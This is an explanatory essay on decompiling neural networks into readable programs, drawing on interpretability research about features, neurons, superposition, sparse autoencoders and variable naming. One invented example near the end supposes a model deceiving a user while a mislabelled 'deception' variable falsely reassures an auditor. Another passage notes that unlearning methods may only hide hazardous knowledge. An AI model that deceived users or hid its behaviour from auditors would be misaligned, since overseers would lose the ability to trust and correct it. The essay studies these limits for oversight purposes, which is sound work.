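If we keep only remainders after dividing by 7, 2 is the second power of 3 and 6 is the third. Multiplying 2 by 6 then amounts to adding 2 and 3, which gives the fifth power of 3. That power is 5, the same remainder that 12 leaves. The network's method turned out to be simple once the researchers described the numbers by their powers. Some of the apparent special cases in a language model could likewise follow a rule that nobody has yet found the right terms for.

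However, modular arithmetic has one exact rule and no exceptions, and these networks trained on nothing else. Most of what people write doesn't follow a single exact rule. Even for ordinary subtraction, which does, Llama learned thousands of small rules instead. One reason may be that sums are only a tiny part of a language model's training text, and a rough method already gets most of them right.

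### Rules and exceptions in GPT-2

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules in how a model handles ordinary text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in the smallest GPT-2 and sampled 100 features from each head. They then tried to predict when each feature would be active, using rules about pairs of words or other features in the text. For example, one feature becomes active when "If" appears and "then" follows later. A feature can have many of these rules, and any one of them is enough to activate it.

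About 100 rules described most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, which still described them less well. Simple rules that pair two words also failed when a third word cancelled the effect. For example, one feature was active at the end of web addresses, where "://" comes before "com", unless the word "twitter" also appeared. More than a quarter of first-layer features had an exception of this kind, and the share was higher in later layers. A few features depended instead on how often a word appeared, such as one that became more active when "games" was repeated.

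People usually work out what a feature means by looking at texts that activate it strongly. Here they would see a list of web addresses and miss the exception for Twitter, which shows up only in texts where the feature is inactive. Code extracted from the weights could include that exception.

The figure of 100 rules is probably too low, because the test would rarely have included near misses, such as a Twitter address. Half of its examples activated the feature very strongly, and the other half, chosen at random, didn't activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues used dictionaries of 2,048 features, and this GPT-2 has 144 heads, so even at 100 rules per feature, describing every feature would take about 29 million rules. The heads have about 28 million weights between them, so the rules would be no shorter than the weights they describe. Many of the rules could probably be merged. One feature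 responds to dozens of pairs such as "vehicle" and "sober", and a person might sum these up as "driving", but a program would still have to specify which words count.

### How much of the code is for rare inputs

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a way to estimate how much of a program would deal with rare inputs. They suppose that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, each of which is a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. A network either has a skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. They also suppose that frequency of use follows a power law, so that the chance of needing the *k*th most common skill is

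*p*<sub>*k*</sub> ∝ *k*<sup>−(α + 1)</sup>

If so, loss should fall steadily as a model grows, at a rate that depends on α. In the Pythia family of language models, the rate implies an α of about 0.083, and so an exponent of −1.083. As a check, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same weights. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two exponents are roughly compatible.

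Suppose a program has a million skills, each skill takes ten lines of code, and every prediction uses exactly one skill. The table shows how many predictions the program could still handle if it kept only the most common skills.

| Skills kept | Lines of code | Predictions covered (exponent −1.083) | Predictions covered (exponent −1.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 50% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 66% | 86% |
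| 10,000 | 100,000 | 80% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 91% | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 million | 100% | 100% |

With the first exponent, nine tenths of the code handles 9 percent of the predictions. To cover 99 percent of the predictions, the program would have to keep about 760,000 of the million skills, or 330,000 with the second exponent. In this model, a network with a thousand times as many weights learns a thousand times as many skills, and the additional skills are all rarer than those the smaller network learned. Most of the extra code in a frontier model's program would therefore handle rare inputs.

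That code needn't consist of special cases. Multiplying on a clock, for example, is a rare skill that follows a general rule. Michaud and colleagues also say that skills may build on one another. If so, the code for rare skills could reuse the code for common ones and take fewer lines. They think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces, and they found that most predictions seem to draw on several skills at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that Michaud and colleagues' model accurately predicts how loss falls with a network's size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

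If the hypothesis is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its skills, which people could perhaps translate into "something like code" and run in place of the network. The rare skills would be hard to check. With the first exponent, the rarest of the million skills comes up about once in 28 million tokens, so even a long series of ordinary tests could easily miss a mistake in its ten lines of code.

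## Finding units that can serve as variables

A rule such as "if the word is *base* and the text is about the military" helps a reader only if something in the network corresponds to each of its terms. Huang and colleagues needed almost no extra work to find the variables in the small programs they extracted, because each one could be traced to tokens and positions. In a large language model, researchers have to find the variables among the activations. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but for several years much of the field thought they mixed too many concepts to serve as variables, and tried to construct better units. In late 2026 some researchers went back to neurons.

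### Why neurons looked unusable

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes two neurons that show the problem. One, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a program stored the second neuron's activation in a variable, a reader couldn't tell from a large value whether the text was Korean or a citation, and every line that used the variable would be just as unclear.

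Uninterpretable neurons seemed to be the norm. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron in that small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, also published in 2023, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which each feature has its own pattern of neuron activations. For example, a network with only two neurons could keep track of cats, cars and boats by setting the neurons to 1 and 0 for a cat, −0.5 and 0.87 for a car, and −0.5 and −0.87 for a boat. A later neuron that detects cats multiplies each activation by the matching number in the cat pattern and adds the results. Neurons that detect cars and boats do the same with their own patterns.

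| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Boat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later neurons discard scores below zero, the three features don't get mixed up as long as only one is present. Two features at once weaken each other, and three cancel out, so this works only if features are rare. Most are, since most pictures contain neither a cat nor a boat. But someone who looked at neuron 1 alone would see it change for all three features and couldn't tell a car from a boat. The network could also have swapped the patterns around without any loss, so a reader can't learn anything about two features from the fact that they share a neuron. If networks work like this, people have to separate the features in a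 whole layer before they can name any variable in it.

### What sparse autoencoders leave over

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt at that untangling. It rewrites the activations *x* of one layer on one token as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, like the cat pattern above, each *f* is the strength of that feature on this token, and *b* is a constant. The autoencoder's first half computes every *f* from *x* with a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. Its second half adds up the patterns. Training brings the sum close to *x* while penalising the total of the *f*s, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations from a layer with 512 neurons. They studied one with 4,096 features most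 closely and found its features easier to interpret than the neurons.

The sum is only approximate. In a decompiled program, the line for a layer would look something like this:

```python
x = base + sum(strength[i] * pattern[i] for i in active) + leftover
```

Every `strength[i]` can have a name, but `leftover` is a list of hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers. Dropping it makes the program less faithful to the model, as Gao and colleagues found with GPT-4.

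*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined what the leftover contains in language models with 2 to 9 billion weights. A weighted sum of the original activations predicted about half of the leftover on average, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent depending on the dictionary and the layer. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries got larger, so it probably includes features that a larger dictionary would find. The rest hardly shrank in the middle layers, even when dictionary size increased by orders of magnitude.

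Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each part separately. The one for the stubborn part left 59 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are small, so the main reason to think the stubborn part is different in kind is that it doesn't shrink. A better method of choosing the active features cut the total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely reduced the stubborn part. That part also matters for the model's predictions, since leaving it out raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

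A feature that people can describe may still be an artefact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites cases where sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which hadn't learned anything. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Anyone proposing a new kind of variable for decompiled code should first try the method they used to find it on an untrained network.

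### The cat-and-car neuron, seven years later

Cammarata helped build the case against neurons while at OpenAI, and the October 2026 essay re-examines its most famous examples. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, "We were looking at it wrong". According to the summary, Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that appears in both. On this account, the neuron responds to a single feature, which researchers missed because they were looking for an object, and `v_shape` would be a good variable name for it.

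Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the car feature stored as a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. But Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the structure they had described.

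He also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Even the smallest versions were broadly legible, though their neurons covered coarser concepts. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is the essay's best evidence against superposition, because if networks overlap unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons. But the evidence comes from an image classifier, which has far less to represent than a language model.

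Cammarata proposes that neurons which still seem to have several jobs are the result of recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job during training and then takes on neighbouring ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it combined two unrelated things. People with enough imagination can find a link between almost any two things, but a record of the neuron's training makes the idea testable. Each new job should appear next to an existing one, whereas superposition would allow any pairing.

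Even if superposition is wrong, neurons don't automatically become good variables. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways for a neuron to end up with several jobs. One is that the network has no more features than neurons, but the features point in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a further cause when they forced small models to use very few neurons at a time. They explain it with a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token:

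- If the neuron turns on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If it turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training favours the neuron with two jobs because its loss is lower, and the calculation holds even if A and B are unrelated. Arbitrary mixtures can therefore arise without superposition, and only observation can show how common they are in real models.

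The answer may also depend on the network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's view that older architectures are messier, but it also means a decompiler can't assume that neurons are clean.

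### Ninety percent with one main job

Cammarata's headline figure for language models concerns Qwen3-32B. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums of the numbers in the token's vector, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the gate works like a switch. When the gate is on, the up value determines whether the activation is positive or negative. Positive and negative activations push the model's output in opposite directions and often have different triggers. Cammarata therefore treats each sign, or pole, as a separate unit, much as a programmer might split one variable into two.

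In preliminary audits, about 90 percent of the poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so the last group alone would be 65,000 to 130,000 variables without a clear meaning.

Cammarata warns that the 90 percent depends on the auditor's thresholds. The auditor has to decide how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. The auditor also has to decide what counts as one thing, for instance when a neuron responds to similar idioms in two languages. The auditing tool made mistakes too, such as marking some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was predicting "boat"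 as the next word. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 percent of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the 2023 figure of 1.7 percent and the 2026 figure of 90 percent, so the difference does not measure how much cleaner language models have become. Most of the threshold problems are tolerable for decompiling, though. A variable called `titanic` that is sometimes slightly above zero for other ships would not mislead a reader much, but a program that has to match the network exactly would still need to calculate those small values.

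### Testing the neurons of one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the technical companion to the essay, and Cammarata is a coauthor. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. On every token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer and raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

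The 2.9 percent rise is small but not negligible. In the Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues studied, loss falls so slowly with size that one would expect the same rise from using a model with about 30 percent fewer weights. An average can also hide a large loss on rare tokens. The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so a program that covers all inputs still needs nearly all the neurons.

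The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. In one of several tests of the descriptions, called detection, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when it had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. The descriptions therefore carry some information, but random text makes the test easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "US states" would score almost as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention any state. Near misses, such as passages about Utah, would make the test harder and more useful, because those are the cases where a program's exceptions matter.

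For simulation, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and the estimates took the place of the real values. Tigges and colleagues measured the result as

share recovered = damage undone by the estimates ÷ most damage that the test could undo

and got 73 percent. Suppose that removing a neuron does 100 units of damage and that the test could undo at most 80 of them. The estimates would then undo about 58. The score applies to strong activations, where neurons have most of their influence: above the 97th percentile on the positive side and below the 3rd on the negative side. It also comes from single neurons in a model that is otherwise intact. Paulo and Belrose's descriptions hardly helped when they replaced a whole layer at once, and a score of 73 percent for one neuron at a time doesn't show that the newer descriptions would do better.

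In the most persuasive test, a model wrote passages meant to activate particular neurons. These passages activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions of the neurons merely fitted the collected examples. The test still provides little evidence about where a neuron stops responding.

Tigges and colleagues also sorted each neuron's strong activations into groups, which they call modes, by the neurons that caused them and the neurons that used them. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

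In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that all of this depends on which texts the researchers used, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens known to disrupt models, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. These are the inputs an auditor worries about most.

Earlier work on SoLU, an activation function Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to read, gives another reason to expect surprises on such inputs. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses the suspicion that SoLU produced two tiers of features: those that lined up with neurons, which dominated whenever they were present, and others that had a large effect only when the first kind was absent. If ordinary models have anything similar, weak activations that hardly matter on normal text could matter a great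 deal on gibberish.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's triggers can seem unrelated even when its effect on the output is clear. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, judge neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what triggers them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when a prompt asks about a certain password-cracking tool and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely (the tool is John the Ripper). An automated description of the neuron's triggers didn't mention John.

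This works because a neuron's effect is always its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, so the activation can change the strength and sign of what the neuron adds but not its content. For decompiling, neurons have an advantage over a sparse autoencoder because their contributions add up to exactly the hidden layer's output, with no `leftover` term.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They interpreted vectors with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The J-lens averages the effects of small changes over many positions in text, and some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have built a version that filters out much of this noise, and the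 count would be worth repeating with it.

Researchers had also worried that the same concept might take a different form in each layer, so a decompiler would have to keep redefining its variables. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. A program could therefore define a variable once and use it many layers later.

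Their result on facts is less convenient, because making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. The neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still follow how the model recalled it. But the fact would be the combined effect of many lines, each of which also helped with other facts, rather than a row in a table. To shorten the reading by setting a model's facts aside, somebody would first have to collect the pieces of each fact and separate them from the code around them. Correcting a single drug dose could mean editing dozens of lines without disturbing anything else they do.

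In Shone and Dunlap's second post, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The researchers also used neurons to help show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to delete hazardous knowledge, seem only to hide it.

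### More variables in larger models

Most of these results come from one or two models each. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within the 2.9 percent that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. In all four families of dense models, which use every weight on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

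| Family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person looking at one neuron per second would need ten eight-hour days to look at the 286,000 variables behind a single token. If the trend in Gemma 3 continued, a dense model with a trillion weights would need about 3 million variables per token. A mixture-of-experts model of that size would need fewer.

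The study also makes the 92.2 percent figure look less impressive. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has one expert that is active on every token, and they left it unchanged. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the model was keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 percent.

Mixture-of-experts models add another complication, because a router selects which experts process each token. A neuron whose expert receives only a few kinds of token will look selective whatever it does. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the same tokens as when the router did, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It is not yet known whether this is also true of the model Tigges and colleagues used. If it is, each variable in the program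 would need a condition specifying which tokens it applies to.

*LLMs are not already clean* counts how many neurons a model needs. It doesn't test whether each neuron has one job, so despite its title, it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 percent. A program's variables can each be clear even if there are far too many of them.

### Variables without statements

According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it didn't significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic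 impression. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's remark was fair in October. The technical paper that followed in November answers part of it with measurements on only one model. The second half of his objection still stands, because a program needs more than well-named variables. It also needs statements that specify how each variable follows from earlier ones.

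Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be true. There is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a model people understand, and the result changes a lot if one counts connections instead of neurons. Every neuron in Qwen3-32B can directly influence every neuron in every later layer, which makes about 1.3 trillion pairs, or 40 times the number of weights. A hundredth of a percent of that is 130 million connections, far more than anyone has explained. This count excludes the influence a neuron can have on later tokens through attention.

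Most of those connections are probably too weak to matter on a given input. Arora and colleagues can trace sparse circuits from neuron to neuron, and the modes that Tigges and colleagues identified show which neurons drive which in particular passages. But a circuit traced on one prompt includes only the connections that mattered for that prompt. Since a line of code has to be right for every input, someone would have to merge the circuits from many prompts and check that the merged line still predicts the neuron's activation on new ones.

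Anthropic's interpretability team, the group best known for this kind of work, currently has other priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into components. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning.

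For now, a decompiler that starts from neurons could put a meaningful name on the left-hand side of most lines. For a neuron in Qwen3-32B's last layer, the right-hand side would be a sum over up to 1.6 million earlier neurons, plus the attention heads' contributions. Nobody yet knows how many of those terms a faithful program could leave out.

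## Naming the variables

In the 2023 talk, Olah showed pictures of what neurons in InceptionV1 respond to. Software makes each picture by adjusting random noise until the neuron becomes strongly active. In answer to an audience question, Olah said that the pictures were "just variable names". One neuron's official designation, 4C447, meant something only to Olah, who had spent years with the model. A picture of a car is a more helpful name, but the weights determine whether the neuron detects cars. Anyone who doubts the name can check which earlier neurons feed into the neuron, then check those neurons' names in the same way, back to the input. Olah admitted that this is a lot of work.

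Names have no effect on what a program does. If someone shuffled all the names in a decompiled model, its match accuracy would stay the same, so a test of faithfulness can't detect a wrong name.

### The same code with and without names

Here are the first four lines of the string-copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted, in simplified notation with numbered variables:

```
s1 = select(pos == my_pos - 1)
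a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(a1 == my_token, if_marker: a1 == START)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
```

And here they are with descriptive names:

```
back     = select(pos == my_pos - 1)
previous = aggregate(back, token)
match    = select(previous == my_token, if_marker: previous == START)
next_up  = aggregate(match, token)
```

The two versions contain identical instructions. In the first, a reader at line 3 has to go back to line 2 to see what `a1` holds, and then to line 1 to see what `s1` selects. In the second, `previous == my_token` is nearly self-explanatory. The names save only a few seconds here, because the numbered variables are never more than a few steps from the input. For a neuron in the fortieth layer of a language model, the chain back to the input is far too long to follow, so a reader has to trust the names.

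The name `next_up` is also misleading when a number appears twice in the string, because the variable then holds a blend of two symbols. Someone reading `a2` instead would have to work out what the variable held and might notice the problem.

### What good names are worth

Good names help programmers, though less than one might expect. In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues had 128 people read up to twelve functions of 8 to 36 lines, without comments, and describe what each one did. Each function had versions with full words (`isPrimeNumber`), abbreviations (`isPriNum`) and single letters (`pn`) as names. On a scale from 0 to 5, the descriptions averaged 3.91 for words, 3.72 for abbreviations and 3.10 for letters. The difference between words and abbreviations was not statistically significant.

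Only three of the twelve functions individually showed a significant effect. For quicksort, a standard sorting method, single-letter names did no harm, apparently because people recognised the method from the structure of the code. Names should therefore matter more in a decompiled model, where few of the procedures will be in any textbook.

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019), in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, measured speed instead. They asked 72 professional C# developers to find bugs in 15-line functions. The developers worked 19 percent faster when the variable names were words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. The effect size, which compares the average difference with how much people vary, was 0.31 against letters and 0.34 against abbreviations; 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Names made no difference when the task was to find a syntax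 error such as a missing bracket, which doesn't require understanding the code.

Hofmeister and colleagues think words help because their meanings make it easier to form a mental picture of how the code works. The versions with letters had a comment at the top explaining what each letter stood for, and people went back to it more often than they did when the code used words. A decompiled program with numbered variables would have no such comment, so readers would have to work out the meanings themselves.

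More detailed names can help further. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compared short names such as `input` with longer ones such as `notConverted`. The 88 Java developers in the study found bugs 14 percent faster with the longer names, a difference that was only just significant (effect size 0.27). The 43 more experienced programmers gained the most, averaging 160 seconds with the longer names and 208 with the short ones (effect size 0.52). The other 45 showed no significant gain, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove the two groups differ.

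The blog Shape of Code (2026) describes naming as a matter of opinion and habit, with "almost no experimental evidence" behind it. That seems too harsh, but all three experiments used code that fits on about a page, where a reader can work out what a badly named variable means from the surrounding lines. Good names would probably save more time in a program of millions of lines, though none of the experiments tested this. Good names also can't make up for too many variables. In Lawrie and colleagues' study, people described functions with about five meaningful names best and did worse as the number grew, whereas the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token.

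### What wrong names cost

In these experiments, people who knew what the code did chose the names. Nobody knows in advance what the variables in a neural network stand for, so software would have to guess their meanings, as it already does for people who reverse engineer ordinary programs. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested whether such guesses help. They recruited 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, 30 of them students, and asked eight questions about four decompiled functions. For each function, a participant saw either the standard decompiler's output or the same code with names and types suggested by DIRTY, a machine-learning tool.

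The suggestions made no significant difference to how many questions people got right or how long they took. On one function they did clear harm. It visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each. Simplified, the two versions looked like this:

```
# standard decompiler
postorder(a1, a2, a3):
    v5 = a2(a3, a1)

# with suggested names
postorder(t, e, cmp):
    ret = e(cmp, t)
```

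Participants had to say which argument was the tree, which was the function to call and which held extra information. The code calls the second argument, so it must be the function. But DIRTY had named the third argument `cmp`, short for "compare", and given it a type that marked it as a function. Almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw the suggested names got it wrong.

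Participants who avoided the mistake said they had looked at how the code used each argument, while those who made it had mostly relied on the names and types. Across all the questions, participants who answered wrongly rated the suggested types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did. Yet participants strongly preferred DIRTY's names to the standard ones, so asking readers whether they like the names won't reveal whether the names are good.

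DIRTY is not a strong tool by current standards. *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, a paper on the same problem, reports that DIRTY and a similar tool generalise poorly to unfamiliar functions. A current language model would probably have got `cmp` right. But Yang and colleagues point out that as tools produce more readable output, people trust it more and are less likely to check the names that are still wrong.

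### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their AI programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" in a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs proving, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince someone that it did any understanding.

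Programmers sometimes name code for what they would like it to do instead of what it does. McDermott admitted to making this mistake himself, according to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a summary of McDermott's paper of the same name.

McDermott's targets had at least written the code they were naming. When an AI system names a feature in another model, neither it nor anyone else has written that code. Suppose it looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, finds that they are all about people lying, and calls the feature `deception`. The decompiled program might then contain these lines:

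```python
# invented example
if deception > 0.5:
    raise_chance("sorry", deception)
```

The feature behind this variable might respond only to stories about liars, or to users who accuse somebody of lying, and stay at zero while the model itself deceives a user. A reader could still easily conclude that the model notices when it is deceiving someone and tends to apologise. An auditor who watched the variable for signs of dishonesty would then be falsely reassured.

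McDermott's remedy still works here. An auditor can rename the variable to G0034, give the code to someone who hasn't seen the original name, and see whether that person would also call it "deception" after experimenting with the code. This takes much longer than reading a label, so it is practical only for the variables that matter most.

### How software names a neuron

The usual way to name a neuron or feature is to collect texts that strongly activate it and ask a language model what they have in common. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) does this for features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers often find the same feature through several overlapping labels, so they give a language model those labels and the activating texts and ask for one short name. This often replaces a broad genre label with the name of a specific storytelling technique. They discard features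 that mostly track formatting or metadata, and keep a name only if later tests support it. Someone decompiling a whole model can't be so selective, because even variables that track formatting affect the output and need names.

To score a neuron's name, researchers test whether another model can use it to predict when the neuron will be active. Tigges and colleagues got 95 percent on one test and 73 percent on a stricter one. A bad name can score above 95 percent on an easy test. Suppose a neuron responds to drug doses, and 100 passages in a million contain one. The table compares three possible names, using invented numbers.

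| Name | Passages that fit the name | Share of those that activate the neuron | Share of activating passages that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `medicine` | 5,000 | 2% | 100% |
| `insulin_dose` | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| `drug_dose` | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The name `medicine` is too broad, like "US states" for the Colorado neuron. On a test with equal numbers of activating and random passages, a judge who uses this name to tell them apart will be right more than 99 percent of the time, even though 98 percent of passages about medicine don't activate the neuron. The name `insulin_dose` is too narrow. If the ten strongest activations all involve insulin, a test that uses only those will give the name a perfect score, so the test also needs weaker activations.

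A name can also describe the wrong kind of property. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) has an example in its title. If a feature responds to "coffee" and "coffins" because they are spelled similarly, `coffee` is the wrong name no matter how many of its top texts mention coffee.

The hardest mistakes to notice are names that are right for one collection of texts and wrong for another. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google described this in 2021 as an "interpretability illusion". The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT often shared a clear pattern, but the sentences that activated the same neuron most in another dataset could share a different, equally clear one. One reason was that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. If a neuron responded to lists of short items, it would look like an ingredients neuron in a collection of recipes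 and a team line-up neuron in sports reports, and either name would score well on the texts it came from.

Using a better language model to write the names did not solve the problem. In 2023, Jing Huang, Chris Potts and colleagues checked names that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a version of GPT-2. Even the highest-scoring names were often wrong about when the neuron was active, and changing the neuron's activation had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept in the name. Newer names are probably much better, but in 2026 testingthewaters raised essentially the same objection, that everything depends on which texts researchers use.

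### Concepts that have no word

Some variables may have no good name because people don't have the concept. Often a phrase will do instead, such as "the previous symbol matches the current one". Programmers can also make up a word and define it, as mathematicians do. This works only if somebody can write the definition, which may not be possible for a concept that a network learned from millions of examples.

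A group led by Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried teaching such concepts without words. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and chose board positions in which each concept determined the best move. Four grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions, then studied others along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried a new set. The grandmasters' performance improved, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Grace Huckins. Their comments also suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the moves.

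This answers at least part of Daniel Filan's doubt that people could learn anything new about a game from the inside of a network. But there were only four players, and people tend to get better at a type of puzzle with practice. It is also hard to tell how completely the players understood the ideas. The players were also among the best in the world at the game, while most readers of a decompiled program would know much less about whatever a given variable represents.

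Huckins notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would want to explain their methods to one another. A team reading a large program would also need to explain what its variables mean. If a reader has a feel for a variable but can't describe it, they can't write a useful comment for the next person, who would have to do the puzzles too. If 1 percent of a million variables were like this and each took an hour to learn, every reader would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years.

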